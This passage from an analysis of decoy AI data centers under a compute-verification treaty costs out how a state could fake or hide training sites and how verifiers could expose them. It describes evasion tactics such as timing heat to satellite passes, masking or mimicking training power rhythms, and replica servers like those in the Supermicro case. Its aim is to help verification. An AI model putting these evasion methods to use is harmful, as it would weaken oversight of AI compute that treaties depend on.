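At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a continuous load of 10 MW costs about $5.3 million a year.

| Share of the time running | 10 MW load | 100 MW load |
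|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.3 million a year | $53 million a year |
| 50% | $2.6 million a year | $26 million a year |
| 25% | $1.3 million a year | $13 million a year |
| 10% | $0.5 million a year | $5.3 million a year |

These figures cover only the power the chips would use. Matching the peak draw of the two example sites, including overheads, would raise the cost of continuous power to $6.3–7.4 million for the smaller site and $63–74 million for the larger. The cost also depends on the state's power supply. A state with hydropower it cannot sell would lose very little by using it on a decoy, whereas a state with shortages would have to take the power from factories or homes.

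Electricity is cheap compared with the building if the deception is short. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a continuous load would have to run for about two and a half years to cost as much as the cheapest empty imitation, and for more than seven years to match the most expensive one. But the deceiver has to keep paying for as long as the site needs to look active, so the decoy costs more the longer the verifier waits.

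A dummy data center also needs equipment that uses the power, such as load banks, which are sets of electrical resistors that turn it into heat. Contractors normally use them to test a new data center before it opens. At an assumed price of $50,000 to $100,000 per megawatt, load banks would cost the deceiver $0.5 million to $1 million for the smaller site and $5 million to $10 million for the larger. Cryptocurrency-mining machines would give off the same heat, and the income from mining would cover part of the bill.

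Load banks would not look suspicious at a nearly finished data center, but they would if they were still there a year later. Many also stand outdoors and blow out hot air, so a thermal image would show the heat in the wrong place. To release the heat through the rooftop chillers, a deceiver would need working chillers, which would add about $18 million to $22 million to the cost of the empty imitation at the 10 MW site. The chillers would therefore cost more than the first few years of electricity.

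A dummy data center could produce heat more cheaply by burning gas than by using electricity. Its transformers would stay cold, however, so a verifier should compare the heat coming from the electrical yard with the heat coming from the roof.

A deceiver could save money by running the load only part of the time. Running it a quarter of the time would save about $4 million a year for 10 MW and $39 million for 100 MW, but a satellite might pass while the site is cold. If the site runs for a share *s* of the time and a verifier takes *n* images at random moments, the chance that the site is warm in every image is *s* to the power of *n*. A site that runs a quarter of the time has a three in four chance of being cold in a single image. Even a site that runs 90% of the time has about a two in three chance of being cold in at least one of ten images.

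Satellite orbits are predictable, however, so a host could time its load to the passes of a single thermal satellite. This would be much harder with 20 passes a day, and the host would save less as the gaps between passes got shorter. One cold image would not expose the decoy, because real data centers also shut down at times. But if a verifier found that the site was warm only when a known satellite passed overhead, the host would struggle to give an innocent explanation.

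Electricity records would reveal part-time operation more reliably than occasional images would. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data center's usual load as high and almost the same day and night. But many lookalikes have the same load pattern, so the records would not identify an AI data center. Getting the records also requires the utility's cooperation, and a utility in a rival state may answer to the government under suspicion.

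### What a faster power meter adds

A meter that takes several readings a second can show what kind of work a data center is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for recognizing AI training from the electricity that enters a facility. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results. Their power use falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

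The method works in four steps:

1. Record the power for five minutes and divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that frame.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest frequencies without jumping around too much.
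4. Report training if the score for that path is above a threshold that only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceed.

The score in the last step is:

Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

The method has to track a changing frequency because the rhythm drifts when a chip slows down or a network link becomes congested. In simulations with moderate drift, it found all the training runs, while a test for a fixed frequency found 23%. With the largest drift Kimpson and colleagues tried, the tracking method still found 96%.

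The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the method found only a third of the training runs. Ordinary billing records, which typically average power over many minutes, would therefore be useless. The verifier must also install and control the meter, so the host must already have granted some access.

If a decoy's only load is a bank of resistors at constant power, the meter will record no regular fluctuations in power. This would not prove that the site is a fake, because a data center running only inference would show none either. But it would help inspectors determine whether the site is training a large model without seeing the servers. That would suit managed access, under which a host answers an agreed question but keeps other information secret.

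A flat reading is not conclusive either. A large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out a real training run's rhythm, so inspectors would have to look for one or put the meter between the battery and the chips. A cheat could also vary the work done in each cycle. The best version of this method Kimpson and colleagues found escaped detection for a full day in 13% of simulated runs, but in a small experiment it needed 93% more computing to train the model equally well. All the detection rates come from simulated power data, so the detection method still needs a test at a real facility.

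A deceiver might instead try to imitate the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues exclude this possibility because an operator hiding training gains nothing by producing false evidence of it, but a decoy's builder wants to produce that evidence. They also acknowledge that their method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, so other repetitive computing or even a power controller could trigger it. At the 10 MW site, a convincing imitation would have to switch about 3 MW up and down every second, and ordinary load banks are probably not designed to do that for long.

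A deceiver who only wants to waste an inspection slot would have little reason to go to this trouble. If inspectors have to visit the site to install the meter, they have already used the slot.

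## Chip deliveries, fiber and staff

A decoy's walls, cooling plant and power supply have to look right from outside, but nobody there can see whether it contains chips. Leaving out the computing equipment, which costs $26 billion per gigawatt, is the deceiver's largest saving. But a real purchase of thousands of AI chips leaves traces in company accounts and customs records, so a verifier who can't see into a building can look there for evidence of where its chips would have come from.

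### How many chips researchers can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, so they estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for.

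These "chips" are probably H100e rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The number of physical chips missing could be smaller, because a newer chip counts as more than one H100e.

Knowing how many chips a company owns also doesn't show where each one is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the number of chips sold from chipmakers' reported revenue, then divides them among customers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. The data do not cover location, and Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the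 chips.

The estimates can also be wrong by as many chips as a verifier is trying to find. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the total for other owners, which inflated that total by around 1 million H100e. If the figure of 3.36 million predates the correction, the true number is closer to 2.4 million. One million H100e would fill at least 100 secret data centers of 10 MW each.

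Smuggling makes it more plausible that a site has some chips missing from delivery records. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, of which indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If all 660,000 were H100s, they would fill 66 to 80 sites of 10 MW each.

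Chips smuggled into China make a decoy there more believable, even if they are all running in commercial data centers elsewhere, because an analyst who finds a suspicious hall cannot rule out that it holds some of them. A decoy would be less believable in a country with no chip industry and no known smuggling, where the deceiver would first have to persuade the verifier that chips had arrived.

### What customs records show

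A legal shipment normally appears in both the exporting and importing countries' customs records, so comparing the two can reveal hidden trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At Epoch AI's price for computing equipment, the $3.2 billion difference would equip about 120 MW of capacity, more than the larger example site has.

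Trade records can also show much smaller shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of less than $270,000. The servers delivered to a real 10 MW site would cost about $260 million, roughly twenty times the value of all 50 shipments combined.

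A smuggler can declare AI servers as something else. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers that the shipper had declared as electric components. A verifier therefore can't conclude that a site has no chips just because nobody declared any. A shipment openly labeled as AI servers and addressed to a supposedly secret site should also arouse suspicion, because a competent cheat would not label it that way.

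Comparing two countries' records would not reliably expose a fictitious delivery either. If the importing state recorded servers that no exporter had sent, the records would show a mismatch like the one between China and Malaysia, where the trade was probably real. To tell a fictitious delivery from a real one, a verifier would have to find out whether any supplier had shipped the servers.

### Why a chip registry would expose a false delivery

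A chip registry is an official list of AI chips that records each chip's owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. Under the system they consider sufficient, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Few companies would need watching, because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

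With a complete registry, a state could not credibly pretend to have received 10,000 new chips unless 10,000 chips were missing from their recorded locations. The verifier could check this without entering the suspect building. If every registered chip were in its recorded location, the building could contain only unregistered chips, most likely ones that somebody hid before the agreement began.

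The verifier could use the number of unregistered chips to limit how many suspect sites might be real:

Maximum number of full secret sites = unregistered capacity ÷ capacity of one site

| Unregistered capacity | Full sites of 10,000 H100e | Full sites of 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e | 100 | 10 |
| 300,000 H100e | 30 | 3 |
| 100,000 H100e | 10 | 1 |
| 30,000 H100e | 3 | 0 |

Suppose 100,000 H100e are missing and 20 suspect sites each look large enough to hold them all. At most one site can be full, so the average chance that a site is full is at most 5%. The verifier still doesn't know which site to visit, and a deceiver can still add decoys, but each new decoy makes the average site less worth inspecting. If the registry accounted for all but 30,000 H100e, the verifier could rule out a full site, though one might still be partly full.

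The calculation is much less useful under a strict agreement. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100e, and 30,000 missing H100e could supply almost 1,900 clusters of about that size. A large building with a few racks in one corner could be a real violation.

A registry would also make decoys less threatening over time. Without one, a verifier has to assume that a 10 MW hall might contain the latest and densest chips. If the registry worked, only old chips could be unaccounted for, and these would gradually fail or become obsolete.

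A state that makes its own AI chips could undermine the registry by leaving some of them off it. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the largest source of new AI computing power in China. The registry would therefore have to include Chinese factories, and inspectors would have to be able to check their output. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make leading AI chips in the next few years, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide.

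A list of locations is useful only if someone can check that it is still correct. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared ways of doing this for US export controls. It considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, as well as inventory software and several ways for a chip to report its position. It looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four criteria.

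A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometers away. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. Location accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

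The location check can show that a registered chip is still near Tokyo, and so can't be in a suspect building in another country, but it can't distinguish between two buildings on opposite sides of a city. A chip that doesn't respond may be stolen, broken or switched off, and the check provides no information about a building whose chips nobody registered.

Some chip owners will soon have to use such a system. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is a tiny part of the world's stock, and a treaty verifier would need access to the data,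 but the software's use at this scale suggests that a registry with regular location checks is technically realistic.

### The Supermicro case

The best evidence on imitation hardware comes from a US criminal case about smuggling. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and then sent large numbers of them on to China without a license.

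The buyer was supposed to be storing the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in their place and showed them to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025. They allegedly used some of the replicas again for a US Department of Commerce inspection that December.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and said the alleged conduct violated its policies. The prosecutors' full account has not yet been tested at trial.

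In the alleged deception, the auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If each was supposed to hold eight chips, as AI servers often do, the total would be about 16,900 chips, enough to fill two 10 MW sites if they were H100s.

Under the same assumption, a 10 MW site would have about 1,000 to 1,250 real servers, which cost about $210,000 to $260,000 each, including networking. No published account of the case gives the price of a replica server, so the table uses an assumed price of $500 to $2,000 for a metal box with enough parts to look right at a glance.

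| | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of eight-chip servers | 1,000–1,250 | 10,000–12,500 |
| Real computing equipment | $260 million | $2.6 billion |
| Replicas | $0.5–2.5 million | $5–25 million |

On these assumptions, filling the racks with replicas costs at most 1% as much as filling them with real servers. But a decoy's builder would usually have little reason to buy replicas, because the aim is to make inspectors suspect a secret cluster and come to look. An empty hall wastes their inspection slot just as well as a hall full of replicas, and the host can explain an empty hall more easily. The defendants in the Supermicro case, by contrast, allegedly wanted inspectors to believe that the servers were there and stop looking.

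Replicas would be more useful at a declared data center. A cheat could remove real chips for use at a secret site and leave replicas behind so the registry still appeared correct. Inspectors would then underestimate how many chips were missing and might dismiss a real secret site as a decoy.

Inspectors can learn little from counting servers. If the prosecutors in the Supermicro case are right, the auditors recorded thousands of servers when the real ones were already in China. A label shows only which server is supposed to be in a box. Inspectors could learn more by switching on a random sample of servers and checking that the chips report their IDs and complete a calculation. A replica without chips would fail this test, although it takes longer than counting boxes.

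Who helps the inspectors also matters. Prosecutors allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering the Commerce officer's questions. The buyer's explanation that it was storing the servers also deserved suspicion, because AI servers lose value as newer ones appear, and a company that spends billions of dollars on them normally wants to use them immediately. Boxed servers also draw no power and give off no heat, so the checks used on a working data center can't confirm what they are.

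The defendants allegedly prepared the replicas before the Commerce inspection, which suggests they knew it was coming. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises a related problem with a US bill that would require exporters to secure AI chips against diversion. The bill accepts "periodic" audits as one way to comply, but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The 24 hours' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues is probably too short for a host to replace thousands of servers, but short notice does not help if the host installed the replicas months earlier.

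The alleged scheme came to light fairly quickly. Prosecutors announced the charges seven months after the company's audit and three months after the Commerce inspection. By then, they had surveillance footage and knew what the defendants had discussed in encrypted messages. Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes.

A treaty verifier could not count on every deception ending this way. US investigators could arrest two of the defendants, but a state that built a decoy would control its own police and courts. The public also hears only about the schemes that fail. Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg because nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden.

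Discovering a decoy after seven months would be too late to recover the inspection slot wasted on it, just as discovery came too late to stop the servers from reaching China. The discovery could still hurt the host, because proof of one decoy would give other states a reason to demand more inspections and distrust the host's explanations.

### Why fiber reveals little

The fiber-optic connection that a data center needs is one of the cheapest parts of a decoy. This estimate uses $20,000 per kilometer for cable on existing poles and $60,000 for buried cable, with higher prices in rock or under city streets. A 10-kilometer connection would cost $0.2 million to $0.6 million, and a second route for reliability would double that. By comparison, the new power line near Cadiz, Ohio, is expected to cost about $3.6 million per kilometer.

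The connection doesn't have to carry much data during training. The chips exchange enormous amounts with one another, but this traffic stays inside the building. The training data has to enter only once, and the finished model has to leave only once. The time for each transfer is:

Transfer time = amount of data in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Training data of 15 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), stored at 4 bytes each, would occupy 60 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could deliver that in about 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, would occupy 2 terabytes and take less than half an hour to send. Training on video would require far more data, but a cheat could truck the data in on storage drives instead of using the network.

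A missing fiber connection therefore doesn't rule out a secret training site, and a fiber connection is only weak evidence of one, because offices, factories and mobile phone masts use fiber too. Satellite images may show the trench while workers are digging it, but not the cable's capacity. A signals intelligence agency might measure the traffic, but encryption would make it hard to tell useful data from meaningless data.

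Fiber would be a stronger clue if it linked several suspect sites directly. A cheat who split one training run among them would need to exchange results among the sites throughout the run. For the trillion-parameter model above, sending 2 terabytes every minute would take about 270 gigabits per second, far more than an ordinary office needs. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that developers are finding ways to train models over slower connections, so this clue will probably weaken.

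### How many people a convincing site needs

Workers are harder to fake than fiber because they know what they have seen. The number of workers depends on whether the site is still under construction.

If labor makes up 30% of construction costs, it would cost $36 million at a real 10 MW site. At $100,000 per worker per year, including overheads, that would pay for an average of 180 workers over two years. The same calculation gives 1,800 for the 100 MW site. An empty imitation costs much less to build, so it would employ about 20 to 60 people at the smaller size and 200 to 600 at the larger. An analyst who counted cars and workers' cabins in satellite images might notice the difference.

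The deceiver could hire more workers to make the construction site look busy. Matching a real data center's labor bill would add $24 million to $32 million at the smaller site, which could more than double the cost of the dummy. Using the same small crew for longer would be cheaper, but the building would take years to finish.

A finished data center needs far fewer people. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and workers need time off. The table assumes three to five such posts for technicians and guards at a 10 MW site, and 10 to 20 at a 100 MW site.

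| | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | 15–25 | 50–100 |
| Daytime staff | 5–10 | 20–40 |
| Total staff | 20–35 | 70–140 |
| Annual payroll at $100,000 each | $2–3.5 million | $7–14 million |
| Annual payroll at $30,000 each | $0.6–1.1 million | $2.1–4.2 million |

Even at the higher wage, a full staff costs less than the $5.3 million or $53 million a year for continuous electricity. A deceiver could probably save money on staff without looking suspicious. With shifts, only about 10 or 15 people would be at the smaller site on an ordinary day, so a nearly empty parking lot would not be strange. At the larger site, though, an analyst would expect several dozen cars, regular deliveries and shift changes.

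A secret project needs researchers to design and train its AI models, although they can work remotely. A verifier might notice if several well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring researchers' employment. A decoy would not need any researchers, so it would not cause such disappearances. But if the state also had a real secret project, a verifier could not use this difference to identify the decoy, because the same missing researchers would make both sites look credible.

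### The risk that someone talks

A site with too few workers looks false, but each additional worker is another person who might reveal the truth. If each person who knows about the deception has the same independent chance *p* of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

Chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody knows the right value of *p* for a decoy, so the table uses two illustrative values.

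| People who know | 0.1% chance per person per year | 1% chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 35 | 3% | 30% |
| 70 | 7% | 51% |
| 140 | 13% | 76% |

Construction adds to the risk of a leak. If 60 workers knew about the deception for two years, the chance would be 11% at the lower value and 70% at the higher one. The larger decoy would be much harder to keep secret for long.

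The formula may overstate the danger, because not everyone at the site has to know. A gate guard might believe the building is full of servers, and a builder might think another contractor will finish the interior. A government can also threaten anyone who talks. However, the workers the site most needs in order to look active are electricians and cooling technicians, and they would soon notice that a supposedly busy hall had no servers. A working cryptocurrency mine largely avoids this problem, since its staff have ordinary jobs and only a few managers would need to know that the state was using it as a decoy.

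Verifiers can make leaks more likely by offering informants protection and money. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. A $1 million reward would equal ten years' pay at the higher wage in the table and more than 30 years' at the lower one. It would also be small compared with the cost of building a decoy.

A tip that a site is empty still needs checking, because a cheat could send a false informant to say that a real data center is empty. Photographs of the interior or copies of purchase records would make the tip more credible, especially if they agreed with thermal images. If the evidence arrived before the inspection, the verifier could inspect another site instead.

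## The total bill for a decoy, from empty shell to working lookalike

A deceiver can stop at clearing land and applying for permits, go on to put up an empty building, or also heat and staff it. It can instead rely on a real business that happens to look suspicious. An empty building costs far more than cleared land, and heating it adds to the cost. A real business may cost nothing extra and can even earn money.

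### Four levels of imitation

Some decoys are cheap to build but expensive to run, so the table compares their net cost over two years:

Net cost = build cost − resale or reuse value + 2 × yearly running cost

A dagger marks every figure that depends on at least one assumed price or percentage, which is nearly all of them. The last column is for a cryptocurrency mine that the state builds from scratch. If the mine already exists, almost all of the costs in that column disappear.

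| | Paperwork and cleared land | Empty shell with visible plant | Powered and staffed shell | New cryptocurrency mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build cost, 10 MW | $1–3 million† | $13–40 million† | $42–82 million† | $9–15 million† |
| Build cost, 100 MW | $12–30 million† | $130–400 million† | $400–760 million† | $93–145 million† |
| Share recovered by resale or reuse | 50%† | 25%† | 40%† | 40%† |
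| Yearly running cost, 10 MW | Under $0.1 million† | $0.2–0.5 million† | $4–9 million† | Between a $3 million loss and break-even† |
| Yearly running cost, 100 MW | Under $0.1 million† | $0.6–2 million† | $40–73 million† | Between a $7 million loss and a $5 million profit† |
| Net cost over two years, 10 MW | $1–2 million† | $10–31 million† | $34–68 million† | $5–14 million† |
| Net cost over two years, 100 MW | $6–15 million† | $100–300 million† | $320–600 million† | $46–101 million† |
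| Build time | 3–6 months† | 18–30 months | 18–36 months | 6–12 months† |
| Checks it survives | Permit and grid records, one coarse satellite image | Daylight photographs | Thermal images, monthly electricity bills | All of these |
| Check that exposes it | A later photograph with no building | A thermal image | A complete chip registry, an informant or an inspection | Mining records or an inspection |

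Cleared land is assumed to cost 10% to 25% as much as the land, site and utility works of a real data center. A cleared site would fool only an analyst who counts announcements. Epoch AI ignores most announcements, because it lists a planned data center only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. An analyst who buys another image six months later and finds no foundations can drop the site.

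The cost of the empty shell includes the building, the dummy cooling units, and guard posts, with one post at the smaller site and four at the larger. The shell's resale value is low because there is no other demand for dummy cooling units.

The powered shell needs working chillers, a grid connection, load banks, fiber and enough deliveries to suggest that servers are arriving. It also needs internal wiring, priced here at 5% to 10% of the cost of a real data center's electrical plant. At the 10 MW site, these additions cost $29 million to $42 million, including $18 million to $22 million for the chillers.

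A decoy can run below full power without looking odd, which lowers its electricity bill. AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. At the assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the 10 MW site would spend $3.8 million to $5.9 million a year on power, including overheads. Staff account for the rest of the running cost.

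A powered shell may be poor value if the state could later use a real data center. For a real, fully fitted 10 MW building, a two-year delay costs $20 million. Two years of electricity and staff bring the total to between $29 million and $39 million, close to the cost of the cheapest powered shell.

### Why the signatures have to agree

Analysts can estimate a site's power from several kinds of evidence, and at a real data center the estimates usually agree. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and others from the cooling equipment and the chips. All six fell between 139 MW and 190 MW. A decoy with enough chillers for 100 MW but transformers only as warm as a 20 MW load would make them would stand out, although a mismatch doesn't prove that a site is a decoy. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha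 site, for example, can remove far more heat than one building there is thought to produce.

This means that a deceiver gains little by perfecting one signature while neglecting another. If the checks are independent:

Chance of passing every check = chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second × …

A decoy with a 90% chance of passing each of five checks has a 59% chance of passing them all. If its chance of passing the thermal check is only 10%, its chance of passing all five falls to 7%. Perfecting the other four signatures would raise that chance to no more than 10%.

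The United States once planned a deception that depended on matching every signature. In the late 1970s, its military planners expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Under their plan, known as the "shell game", 200 new MX missiles would be moved among 4,600 concrete shelters, according to *MX Missile, Shelter, Launch Methods Undergo Testing*. Each missile would have 23 shelters, and the Soviet Union would have to attack all of them to be sure of destroying it.

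The MX plan would work only if Soviet sensors could not tell which shelter held the missile. The Pentagon therefore added simulators, or dummy missiles, in April 1980, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office. The simulators had to match the real missiles in weight, heat and anything else a sensor might detect. They also had to be indistinguishable from real missiles on the road, so the designers chose a transporter that hid its load from view between shelters.

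The Air Force was also considering ways to keep the missiles' locations secret, and GAO warned that some of these measures could restrict public access to the surrounding land. It recommended that the Secretary of Defense tell Congress how the Air Force would enforce them and what new or amended laws they might require. A year into full-scale development, the Pentagon had still not settled the performance requirements for many of the ground systems.

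Radio signals were another possible giveaway. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, examined them in *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter of its own MX study. According to the chapter, direction finders can locate some kinds of radio transmitter, but the narrow beams used at the highest frequencies are nearly impossible to detect from outside the beam. OTA thought that enough money and effort would produce an acceptable communications system for the shelters, and that this system would not be a major part of their cost.

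OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) identified five ways of basing the missile that looked feasible and gave it a reasonable chance of surviving an attack, but each had serious risks, high costs, important uncertainties or other significant drawbacks.

Cheap hiding places can add up, as the MX missile budget shows. GAO reported a lifetime cost of about $34 billion in 1978 dollars. Facilities and their construction cost $9.5 billion, or about $2 million for each of the 4,600 shelters, including roads and bases. Missile procurement cost $12.7 billion, or about $64 million for each of the 200 missiles. Each shelter would therefore have cost about 3% as much as a missile, but all the shelters together would have cost three quarters as much as all the missiles. This comparison is rough because the procurement money also covered the simulators.

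The shell game also depended on a limit on Soviet weapons. GAO warned that without a treaty, the Soviet Union could build enough warheads to neutralize the shelters. The Air Force's options for expanding the system in response would have cost another $13 billion to $31 billion in 1980 dollars. A decoy data center has the same weakness, because it loses much of its value if the verifier can afford to inspect every suspect site.

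The Reagan administration canceled work on the shelters in October 1981, so the Soviet Union never got to test the simulators. MX is therefore evidence of how much work it takes to match signatures, but not of whether the match would have succeeded.

An AI decoy is harder to make convincing than an MX simulator in one respect. The MX designers had the real missile, so they could alter both it and the simulator until the two gave off the same traces. A state without a secret data center has to guess what foreign analysts expect one to look like. But the decoy doesn't have to be as good as an MX simulator, because a verifier that thinks a site is probably empty but can't be sure may still inspect it.

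### Cryptocurrency mines

A working business produces consistent signatures without faking them. A bitcoin mine's transformers are warm because its machines are running, and its staff have real work to do.

*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (US Energy Information Administration, 2024) counts 137 American mines. The agency could establish the maximum power use of only 101 of them. Those 101 have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW each, the same as the larger example site.

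The list is also incomplete. EIA compiled it from trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' replies to members of Congress, and had both location and capacity for only 52 mines. It planned a mandatory survey to fill the gaps but later discontinued the emergency data collection. The Congressional Research Service still relied on the January 2024 data in *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), and cautioned that the map was not a complete inventory. If the American government doesn't have a full map of the mines in its own country, a foreign verifier is unlikely to have one either.

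Whether a mine pays for itself depends on the price of bitcoin and the amount of electricity that miners use. According to CRS, the network rewards miners with 3.125 bitcoin about every ten minutes, or 450 a day. At the March 2026 price of about $71,000, that is worth $32 million a day. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that miners were drawing 19 GW in January 2024, or 456,000 megawatt-hours a day. The average income is therefore:

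$32 million ÷ 456,000 megawatt-hours = about $70 per megawatt-hour

At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity takes most of the income. A 10 MW mine running at 80% of capacity, the rate EIA used, would have about $0.7 million a year left to pay its staff. With the payroll assumed for a data center of that size, the mine would at best break even and at worst lose $3 million a year.

These results are very uncertain. The Cambridge estimate ranges from 9 GW to 44 GW, which would put average income at $146 per megawatt-hour at the low end and $30 at the high end. If miners use more electricity now than in 2024, the income is lower. A state with surplus hydropower could mine at a profit when others could not.

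A cryptocurrency mine is also cheap to build. Hut 8's powered site in Texas cost the equivalent of about $4.4 million for 10 MW, and mining machines at an assumed $0.5 million to $1 million per megawatt would bring the total to between $9 million and $15 million. That is near the bottom of the range for an empty dummy data center, so giving a decoy a believable purpose can cost less than leaving it empty.

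A cheap cryptocurrency mine doesn't look much like an AI data center. Miners often stack their machines in shipping containers, which an analyst would not confuse with a large hall surrounded by chillers. Putting the machines in a convincing hall would cost about as much as the powered shell, but the mining income would cover much of the electricity bill, so a verifier who finds a warm decoy should expect mining machines rather than load banks.

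A mine's electricity use can also help a verifier recognize it. Mines in Texas often cut their consumption when power is expensive, and they are major participants in a program that lets large industrial users reduce demand by up to 1,530 MW. An AI developer with billions of dollars of chips has much less reason to stop work because prices are high for a few hours. A verifier could compare a site's load with the local price of electricity, if it had access to both. A cheat could imitate the pattern, but only by interrupting its training runs.

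A verifier can also screen a site by checking its bitcoin payments. On the Cambridge estimate, a mine that uses 10 MW should earn about a quarter of a bitcoin a day. The payments appear on a public ledger, and the pools that most miners use record each member's contribution. If the payments match the site's power use, little electricity is left for AI. The verifier would have to confirm that the payments came from the machines at that site, because a cheat could present another mine's earnings as its own. An honest owner would usually have good reason to cooperate, so a refusal would be suspicious, but it would not show whether the site was a real secret data center or a decoy whose owner wanted an inspection.

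Inside the building, Bitcoin miners are easy to tell from AI servers because their chips are designed only for mining and can't train an AI model. But the largest mines have as many as 100,000 machines, and under the strict limit that Scher and colleagues propose, hiding three ordinary eight-chip AI servers among them would be a violation. Inspectors would therefore have to search the whole site before clearing it.

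Cryptocurrency mines in China may be the most useful to a deceiver. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, but some miners reportedly continued illegally. CRS cites a 2024 survey in which the United States accounted for 75% of the power use that miners reported and China was not among the top five countries. But illegal miners would be unlikely to answer a survey, so it is weak evidence of how many are left. An illegal mine gives off steady heat, draws unexplained power and has an owner who wants to hide it. From outside, it resembles a badly hidden AI data center more closely than a legal mine does, and the state doesn't have to build it or even know that it exists.

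### Converted mines, cloud data centers and idle halls

A verifier can't permanently rule out a cryptocurrency mine, because its owner could convert it to AI, as some owners already have. Core Scientific, an American mining company, began converting several of its mines in 2024 to house AI chips for the cloud company CoreWeave. These sites are attractive for their power supply, which often outlasts the business that first used it. In Rockdale, Texas, two mines that may each need up to 500 MW stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter. Mining machines are also modular, so a miner can truck them away and leave a site with a working substation.

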